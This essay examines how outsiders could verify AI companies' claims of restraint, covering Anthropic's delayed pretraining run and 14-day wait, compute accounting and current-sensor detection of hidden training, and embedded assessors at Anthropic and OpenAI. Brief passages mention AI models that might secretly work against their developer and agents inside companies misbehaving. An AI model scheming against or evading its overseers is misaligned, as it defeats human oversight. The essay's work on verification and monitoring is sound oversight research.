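On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. One was to move the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, the delay will last at least six weeks, or longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It said no security incident had prompted the decision.

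Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date or would see the day pretraining began. Freedom Bunker quoted a critic on X who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and rebranding the delay as moral restraint.

The best reply to this accusation is in Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October. In the part that Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the stated purpose was to strengthen protection against theft of model weights and intellectual property. Anthropic therefore put both the delay and a security reason in writing before November began, so it cannot have made up the explanation after missing a November start.

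Anthropic could still have known in October that the run would not be ready, and have given the more respectable of two reasons. The quoted wording includes neither the old date nor the new one. The filing, as reported, mentions only theft, while the essay adds alignment. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, given the legal risk of a false statement in a prospectus. But that risk does more to deter an invented delay than a selective account of motives, because a company with two real reasons can leave one out without lying.

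Caution and unreadiness may both explain the same delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If it meant to train the next model there and the clusters were not secure by November, it waited for security reasons and was also behind schedule. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, many from pretraining and other model-building teams, to work on security, alignment and monitoring, and it was moving more than 100 others. Losing those people could have slowed the preparations. The transfers are still useful evidence, because an auditor could check them against staff records, and a company that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to reassign so many engineers.

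Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic could use the chips for other research or for customers in the meantime, and the January run can include any improvements its researchers find before then, so the delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress.

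Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but that doesn't show that investors saw no cost. They had known since October about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic joined a major stock index at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay.

The delay goes beyond what Anthropic had led investors to expect. In the prospectus, as thezvi reads it, Anthropic offered to slow down only together with the rest of the industry. No rule or earlier promise required this delay or will determine when it ends. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that training a new model and answering customers' questions look the same from outside, so an outsider cannot time the delay by watching a data centre. An embedded assessor could perhaps confirm the start date, if Anthropic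 allowed it to publish what it saw.

Freedom Bunker reports that in the same announcement, Anthropic said it will not release further frontier models to the public until it is better at detecting misuse. It also cites unnamed people who claim that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. If that is true, holding back releases could be costly. But Fable 5.2 had come out only three weeks earlier, so Anthropic may not have planned another launch before January anyway.

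### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training any future model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Mathur reports that the rule exempts security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and that the company calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

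Unlike the six-week delay, the rule can be tested by a verifier who doesn't know an old schedule. It specifies a number of days and a forbidden use, and Anthropic announced it before the models existed. The evidence would be a log of which projects used the new model in its first two weeks. Tech Trenches complains that the essay does not say whether anyone will keep such a log, check it or publish it.

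Even with a complete log, the answer would depend on how Anthropic defines which models advance the frontier and when training has finished. Developers often keep adjusting a model for weeks. The exemption is also wide. Mathur mentions that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data to make models better aligned. A new model could apparently help with that work on its first day of internal use, and the cleaner data might also make the next model more capable. An auditor would have to judge such projects one by one.

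How much the wait delays capability research depends on how much the new model would speed it up, since Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make the research 10 percent faster, going without it for 14 days sets the work back by a little over a day. If it would double the speed, the setback is a week. Some of the wait may happen anyway, because Anthropic has to test a new model before its staff can use it. If those tests take ten days, the rule adds only four.

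The table lists what outsiders can confirm about each case and what further evidence would help them tell whether the company held back out of caution or because of a chip shortage, an unfinished product or marketing.

| Case | Rests on the company's word | Has outside support | Observation that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of misuse as the reason | Dates on which each version appeared | Internal messages about misuse and publicity from before the announcement |
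| First Claude, 2022 | When it was ready and why Anthropic waited | Access for approved users only, until Claude 2 | Launch plans and chip forecasts from 2022 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Existence of the model in February, size of the lost lead | Restricted access from April, release of Fable in June | Spare capacity in April and May, and offers that Anthropic refused |
| Training pauses, summer 2026 | Which training stopped and for how long | The break-in, which Hugging Face detected itself | Logs of training jobs before, during and after the pause |
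| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test results and the passing standard | No launch in October | The same tests on GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2, with a standard set in advance |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Safety as the reason for the 13 days | Both launch dates, the discount, the continued limits on the unguarded version | A launch plan from before the announcement, and changes Google made after testers' feedback |
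| Pretraining delay, November 2026 | Original date, new date and reasons | Disclosure of a delay in the October prospectus | Whether chips, data and staff were ready in November, and whether the start follows a security test or a chip delivery |
| 14-day wait, from November 2026 | Whether Anthropic follows the rule | None yet | A log, kept or checked by an outsider, of every project that uses the next frontier model |

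## Accounting for all the compute

Capability research has to run on some chip, so a verifier could check a promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait with a full record of what every chip did in those two weeks. The verifier would compare the recorded chip-hours with the number the chips could have supplied, and look into the difference:

unexplained compute = capacity − recorded use − confirmed idle time

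Compute accounting can show that a forbidden activity did not take place on a set of chips, provided that the records describe each job truthfully and leave too little compute unexplained for that activity. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors have worked on similar problems for much longer.

### Testing a ledger in both directions

To find false entries in a company's ledger, an auditor picks entries and asks for the evidence behind each one, such as a receipt, invoice or delivery note. Auditors call this vouching. If Larkfield's ledger lists a safety test that took 200,000 chip-hours, Larkfield should be able to produce the code, the results and an engineer who ran it.

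Vouching cannot find a missing entry, even if the auditor checks the whole ledger, because it starts from entries that exist. To find missing entries, the auditor has to use tracing, which means starting from the receipts and checking that each appears in the ledger. Suppose 2 percent of Larkfield's chip deliveries never made it into its records. An auditor who traced 100 randomly chosen delivery notes would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of the missing deliveries. The delivery notes should come from the chip supplier, since a company that leaves a delivery out of its ledger can also fail to produce the note.

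Larkfield might be tempted to make both kinds of error, inventing safety research and leaving out capability research. It could do both with one entry that records a million chip-hours of capability research as safety research. Recorded use would still match capacity, so only someone who examined the job itself would notice.

Auditors also like documents numbered in advance, because a gap in the sequence means that one is missing. Chip time can be checked the same way. Over two weeks, or 336 hours, Larkfield's 100,000 chips supply 33.6 million chip-hours, and each one needs an entry, even if the entry is "idle". A list of all the chips shows in advance which entries should exist, as the school calendar did in the Indian camera experiment.

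### Correct declarations and complete ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It distinguishes between whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material exists in the stated amounts, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state has no other material or facilities that it should have declared.

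Inspectors check correctness by adding a plant's arrivals to its opening stock, then subtracting its departures and closing stock. The result, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero because no measurement is perfect. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent. The balance could be off by 80 kilograms without any cheating, yet the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

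Completeness is harder to check. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on declared material, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at a site they visited regularly. The IAEA later gained wider powers to visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. Samples taken in North Korea in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

South Africa was more like a developer that wants credit for restraint. It had built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1991, so it wanted inspectors to believe that it had no hidden stock. The inspectors went through years of operating records from its enrichment plant and concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with what the government had declared. Compute accounting uses the same reasoning, with chip-hours in place of uranium.

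Even a good method leaves some doubt, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a dispute from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

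Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. Suppose 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would find it 6 percent of the time and seven visits 14 percent. Better seismic evidence would improve the odds under either plan, but governments would still have to decide which odds were good enough. The two sides never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

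### From nuclear material to chip-hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, a verifier checks that the developer produced its models and their outputs as it claims, and that they meet any applicable rules. For undeclared uses, the verifier checks that chip time at known data centres is accounted for and that there are no hidden data centres. The report covers agreements between states, and only activities that use thousands of chips for months.

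Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, applies the same split to companies. He argues that a verifier needs compute accounting even for rules that don't mention compute, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule. To check a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, a verifier would have to confirm that no internal job ran the new model for a forbidden purpose, distinguish the company's own jobs from its customers', and account for all the remaining compute.

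*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre operator could show that it had not carried out a large training run. The operator would keep a register of what its chips did, let a verifier check it, and then argue that too few chip-hours remained unverified for such a run.

The share of chip-hours that can go unexplained depends on the rule. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. If each of Larkfield's chips performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, such a run would take about 69 million chip-hours. Larkfield's chips supply 876 million chip-hours a year, so a year's accounts can rule out a secret run if they leave less than 8 percent unexplained. If Larkfield triples its fleet, the limit falls to 2.6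 percent. Better algorithms also make the task harder, because a smaller run can then produce an equally capable model.

### Re-running a sample of the work

A register is useful only if its descriptions are true. A verifier can test them by repeating part of the work. The developer hands over a job's code, its data and a copy of the model saved partway through training. The verifier repeats a short stretch of the job and compares the result with the next saved copy. If they match, the register's description of that stretch is true. The verifier also learns roughly how many chip-hours the stretch needs and can compare this with the number the developer recorded.

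The verifier can re-run a sample of the work instead of all of it. Suppose one chip-hour in twenty belongs to a job with a false description. If the verifier re-runs 60 stretches, chosen at random in proportion to their chip-hours, it has a 95 percent chance of including at least one stretch from a falsely described job. If only one chip-hour in a hundred belongs to such a job, the chance is 45 percent.

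A model can give slightly different outputs when it repeats the same job, so the verifier has to distinguish harmless variation from a false description. The verifier also has to know how efficiently the developer's chips should have run the job. If a re-run suggests that a job needed 100,000 chip-hours and Larkfield recorded 130,000, the other 30,000 may be ordinary waste or may have gone to something else. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the open research problems.

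The developer will also worry about its secrets, since a re-run needs the code and data that competitors most want to see. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an environment that gives the verifier an accurate answer in a format agreed beforehand and reveals nothing else. But according to the article in War on the Rocks, even summary figures can reveal a lot over time, such as how often a laboratory runs large experiments. The verifier may store the figures and analyse them years later with better tools. More checking therefore puts more of the developer's secrets at risk, much as each extra inspection in 1963 would have given the inspectors another chance to spy.

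Changes to the hardware could reduce how much a verifier needs to see. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The processors could jointly certify that nobody had ever trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of chips, without revealing what the chips did instead, but the guarantee would not cover any other chips.

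A cruder option is to make the forbidden activity impractical. Groups of chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model, but they only need to send out text to answer customers. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. These groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run, so the verifier could inspect the cables instead of the code. This would suit a developer that wanted to prove it had paused training, but it would be of little use for a promise about safety research, which often involves training too.

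Opinions differ on how much of this is possible now. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the amount and allocation of compute can be verified today or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, though physical inspection could often substitute for them. The two views are compatible if "verify" means sending people to count chips and read logs at a cooperative company, but not if it means catching a government determined to cheat, which is the case Scher and Thiergart had in mind. The more demanding tools were still not ready to deploy in December 2026, according to a survey of recent work posted on the forum LessWrong by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert.

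### Dean and Larsen's proposal

Most of the methods above are meant for rival states. Dean and Larsen, whose example of a compute disclosure appeared earlier, want AI companies to start with something simpler, an account of how they use their compute. They ultimately want to slow AI development by moving compute from capability research to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They start with accounting because the cap would not work if companies could misreport their compute.

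Each company would first log every job on its chips. For research, an entry would include the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, the person responsible, and the code and data. It would also identify any jobs or AI agents that the job had started, and any agent that had started it. For work that answers questions from customers or staff, the entry would name the model and the account that used it.

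The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, because chips differ in power. Suppose half of Larkfield's 100,000 chips are old and half are new, and a new chip does as much work as two and a half old ones. The fleet is equivalent to 175,000 old chips. If safety research uses 8,000 old chips, its share is 8 percent by simple count but only 4.6 percent by computing power. A simple count would therefore overstate the safety share of a company that gave its safety team the oldest chips.

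Next, AI systems and people together would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, held as spares or not yet in service. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of compute is idle, more than the 4 percent used for research that does not improve capabilities. A verifier therefore has to check the idle hours too, perhaps with power meters, since an idle chip uses much less electricity than a busy one.

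The company would publish the totals every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had not counted as capability research. Each project's chance of selection would be proportional to the compute it used. If capability research actually used a tenth of the compute that the company attributed to other work, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time. Someone would still have to recognise that project from its description.

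Finally, an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Anthropic has said it will let embedded evaluators monitor its compute figures, among other things. Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the disclosure through a channel with penalties for false statements, starting with the safety framework required by SB 53 and later moving to financial filings. They expect this would make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully.

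Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have much more reason to cheat during one. They claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. The figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built, and they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

### What an error of 6 percent would mean

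Dean and Larsen don't specify in their summary of the claim what the 6 percent is a percentage of. The most natural reading is a share of the company's total compute, because the disclosure divides up that total. On that reading, the error for Larkfield's 33.6 million chip-hours would be about 2 million chip-hours, as much as 6,000 chips could supply running nonstop for two weeks.

The table applies this error to Dean and Larsen's two example disclosures, one for a company at full speed and one for the same company after it moves compute away from capability research. The last column assumes the whole error could be in a single category.

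| | Reported share | Chip-hours in two weeks | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research, full speed | 64% | 21.5 million | 58–70% |
| Capability research, slowed | 19% | 6.4 million | 13–25% |
| Other research, full speed | 4% | 1.3 million | 0–10% |
| Other research, slowed | 11% | 3.7 million | 5–17% |

An audit this accurate could confirm the slowdown. Capability research's reported share of compute falls by 45 percentage points, from 64 percent to 19. Even if the first figure is six points too high and the second six points too low, the true share still falls from 58 percent to 25. Competitors deciding whether to slow down too could be confident that most of the reduction was real.

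The audit would be less useful for enforcing an exact limit. A company that reported using 15 percent, the proposed cap, might really be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than allowed.

When safety research is a small share of compute, the error could be larger than that share. If all the "other research" at full speed is safety research, it takes 1.3 million chip-hours, so with an error of 2 million, there might have been none. Likewise, a 6% error in Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending for the first half of 2026 would be about $540 million, more than the rough estimate of $360 million for its safety research.

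The size of the error depends on what the 6 percent is measured against. If it is 6 percent of capability research at full speed, the error is 1.3 million chip-hours, still almost the entire safety share. If it is 6 percent of each reported figure, the safety figure could be off by only about 80,000 chip-hours, and the true share would be between 3.8 and 4.2 percent. That last margin seems too small, because research is hard to classify and one misclassified project could easily use more than 80,000 chip-hours.

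More disclosures would reduce only random error. If the errors were unrelated from one fortnight to the next, a typical error of six percentage points would shrink to about 1.2 in the average of a year's 26 disclosures. Averaging would not remove a consistent error, such as always counting a large project in the wrong category.

It is better for a verifier to check the safety research directly than to infer it from what is left over. Suppose Larkfield's 1.3 million chip-hours of safety research consist of 40 projects. An auditor could check all 40 by reading the code, re-running parts of it and talking to the researchers. Hidden capability research elsewhere in the company would not affect the result, except by making the total larger than reported. To verify a cap on capability research, the auditor has to examine the other 96 percent of the compute as well. A promise to do a minimum amount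 of safety research is therefore easier to check than a promise to limit capability research, if both sides agree on what counts as safety research.

### Standards for counting

Auditors can compare companies only if the companies count compute the same way. Casper, Bailey and Schreier point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that laws increasingly apply only to AI systems above a certain cost or amount of compute, and that unclear counting rules create loopholes. They propose seven principles meant to produce accounting standards that are harder to game, don't discourage companies from reducing risk, and work consistently across companies and countries.

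The second aim can conflict with the first. Suppose a law applies to any model whose development takes more than a certain number of chip-hours. If safety tests count towards the total, a company just below the threshold can avoid the law by testing less. If they don't, it can avoid the law by labelling ordinary development as safety testing. A standard could exempt only named tests that use a known amount of compute, but companies would have no incentive to invent better ones.

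Westover and Sheffield propose a limit on capability research and want a definition of it that reasonable experts would apply the same way, even if they disagreed about whether a project was useful. They say the simplest such definition would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but they reject it, partly because they think companies should be free to use their remaining compute for safety.

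They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a cap, because a few small jobs hardly change the total, but it would be a poor rule for measuring safety work. If Larkfield's auditors ignored every job under 1,000 chip-hours, they would save a lot of time but might overlook most of what its interpretability team did.

### Measuring the electrical current

Logs come from the company, so a verifier wants evidence that the company does not control. One possible source is the electricity a chip draws, because training a model and answering questions load the chip in different ways. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a sensor outside the chip could detect work that the chip's operator had not declared.

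Kimpson clamped a current probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200, an AI chip, and measured the current about 200,000 times a second. The recordings totaled 23.4 hours and covered idle time, answering questions, training and other computing. The experiment allowed the operator to leave the chip idle or use it to answer questions, but not to train a model.

Earlier researchers mostly showed a program labelled examples of training and other work, and two such programs identified training with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. Kimpson instead gave a program recordings of only the permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different. This way, the verifier does not need to predict how someone might disguise forbidden training.

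The program classified the current in five-second windows. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to hide in five ways. In a separate test as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

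The false alarm rate during normal business could be much higher or lower than that, because more than eight of those hours were idle and only about half an hour was spent answering questions. If the overall rate held for 100,000 chips with a sensor on each, Larkfield's auditors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would need a much lower rate or a way to screen the alarms automatically. Kimpson did not test one sensor on several chips.

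The method also depends on the reference, which is the set of recordings of permitted work that the monitor compares everything else with. The verifier has to make these recordings on the operator's own chip. If the reference omits some permitted work by mistake, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly when that work runs. In one test, the reference included no idle time, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Such alarms are useless for monitoring, but the verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

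If the operator is dishonest while the verifier records the reference, the monitor can miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore concluded that a lack of alarms is no evidence that the monitor works. The verifier should witness the recording and test the monitor with known examples of training. The recording should also be spread over several days, even with an honest operator, because monitoring based on references from a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Nuclear inspectors who compare a warhead with a reference warhead face a similar problem, since they must first be sure that the reference is genuine.

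The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and companies train them on many thousands of chips at once. The operator in the experiment also didn't adapt to the detector, but a real cheat might. The results justify testing the method on a large cluster but don't show that it would work there.

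An alarm from even a perfect sensor would show only that a chip did something its operator had not declared, which could be a mistake or an unrelated calculation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which begins an investigation but does not prove a violation. A sensor also could not distinguish safety research from capability research, since both involve training.

### Beyond the chip records

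Accounting for known chips misses any that were never declared. Scher and Thiergart think tracking AI chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread its work across many sites. Inspectors could count the chips when they arrive and use cameras to check that none leave.

For a company like Anthropic, part of this evidence already exists outside its control. An auditor could start from SpaceX's securities filing, for example, and check that the capacity Anthropic rents appears in Anthropic's accounts. The auditor could also ask chip makers and cloud companies what they sold to Anthropic. These checks would not reveal chips that a company used through a partner under another name, unless someone in the chain of contracts reported the arrangement.

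Human effort leaves even less trace in these records. If Larkfield moved ten engineers from safety testing to a new product, the chips might run the same automated tests as before while nobody studied the results. The log would still contain every test and its chip-hours. Chip-hours also don't measure the quality of the research.

Full compute accounts could show who used a withheld model, from what date, and how many chips were idle during the delay, but not why the company waited. To learn the reason, a verifier would need the managers' messages from the time or testimony from someone who was present for the decision.

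## Inspection from inside, whistleblowing and legal liability

Employees can often explain why a company skipped a test or delayed a launch, which chip records don't show, because they read the messages and attend the meetings in which managers decide such things. Embedded assessors, who are independent evaluators with access close to an employee's, can learn some of the same facts and may be freer to publish them.

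An insider at Larkfield might have seen the launch plan in January, before anyone had a reason to change it. If that plan set the launch for July and the model came out in September, the two-month delay was real. Insiders also hear about refused requests, which leave little trace in the accounts because the chips go to another team. For example, outsiders learned that OpenAI had refused its Superalignment team's requests for compute only because people familiar with the team told a journalist.

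Unrun tests are also easier to notice from inside. An engineer may remember coding a test that was never run because a product team took its slot in the schedule. The person who maintains a monitoring log probably knows whether a month without entries means that nothing happened or that somebody had switched the monitor off. In a review published in October 2026, METR and Redwood Research found from inside OpenAI that the company had left some training activity unmonitored.

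Most employees know their own team well and the rest of the company mainly by hearsay. An engineer who saw a test cancelled may not know that another team ran it a week later, so a verifier still has to compare several accounts with the records.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an auditor working on site may depend heavily on what the company chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor has taken on trust.

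At AAL-1, described as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular AI system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At AAL-3, they take even less for granted. At AAL-4, they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

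Suppose Larkfield skips a test that would have found a serious flaw. An AAL-1 auditor might find the flaw by testing the model, but might never learn that Larkfield had skipped a test. An AAL-2 auditor could also read the test schedule and question the engineers, which would probably expose an omission that nobody was hiding. If managers had deleted the schedule and told the engineers what to say, only an audit at or near AAL-4 could reliably discover the omission.

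Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The technical obstacle is probably that auditors can't confirm that nothing is missing, because the tamper-proof compute logs that might let them do so are not ready. There are also too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research and trial audits that would make the higher levels practical and affordable.

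An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it remains valid. If Larkfield's auditor approved its monitoring system in March and Larkfield replaced it in April, the approval would lapse automatically.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries evaluators who also work with its competitors could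 leak the architecture, though it says it will generally try to share such details when a risk assessment requires them. For similar reasons, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

The METR team has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval. The highest tier has similar publication rights and adds the employee-like access.

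METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may comment publicly on these redactions, including whether they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

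A decision to withhold a model could well count as a practice. CNA and Infobae do not list safety spending as a subject, but they do not list it as forbidden either, and Anthropic has said separately that embedded evaluators may monitor its compute figures. Publishing the findings would be harder, because Anthropic regards details about its compute and training as commercially sensitive. METR might learn the safety share, or the day a training run began, and then have to leave it out.

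### OpenAI's four assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out their terms:

- Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, whether training encouraged this, and whether OpenAI would notice.
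- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two organisations also intend to arrange a broader review of OpenAI's monitoring but have not agreed on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

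The table compares these agreements with METR's at Anthropic. "No" means the published scope does not include the subject, though an assessor might still come across it.

| Assessor | Safety spending | Release decisions | Training dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not listed, but Anthropic has promised access to compute figures | Probably, as a company practice | Probably visible, but Anthropic may redact them |
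| Apollo at OpenAI | No | No | No |
| METR at OpenAI | No | No | At most for one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Planned for early 2027 | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No | No | At most for the runs it monitors |

In the 2027 follow-up, Transluce is supposed to learn how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. That could help explain a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after its own safety tests. But in the current assessment, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same rule applied in 2027, the public would learn least about the models OpenAI had withheld.

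None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and thezvi considers that check the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI told critics that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

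The rules on conversations make it particularly hard to find omissions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can ask for the results of a test that an employee says took place, but if the employee says a test never took place, there may be no document to ask for, and Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI can refuse, though Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

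### What METR could publish about Anthropic's research

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment, which was separate from the embedded team's work, is a useful test of what inside access can achieve. The evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

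METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. One of METR's measures was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

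Inside access raised METR's estimate of the speed-up above the 1.7 times given in an earlier Anthropic document, because METR could include newer models that the company had not released. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered quickly and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

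The benchmark index could mislead too, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence, and they changed their view of what might slow future progress several times during the assessment. They found no sign of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot form their own view because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

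METR acknowledged that, with most of its best evidence redacted, the public would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, ETV Bharat reports. Both statements can be accurate, because METR can give its honest opinion while readers lack the evidence to check it.

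Companies do not always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. But that report was about the danger that AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, and competitors would probably learn less from it than from an explanation of what makes Anthropic's research faster.

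Publication terms also vary between projects. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Readers therefore need to know the terms of each report, even when comparing reports by the same organisation.

The November assessment included some training dates but did not examine safety spending. Anthropic let METR publish the months when it finished training three unreleased models, the last in September or October. Similar dates for the start of training would be enough to check whether Anthropic moves its next pretraining run from November to January. METR's data also included an unreleased model from 2022. If this is the Claude model that Anthropic says it held back that year, Anthropic could let METR publish the date the model was ready.

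### Too few inspectors, chosen by the company

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compares METR's six-person team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that bank examiners have bigger teams, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access gives them.

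AI can help inspectors analyze internal material, but not yet reliably. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

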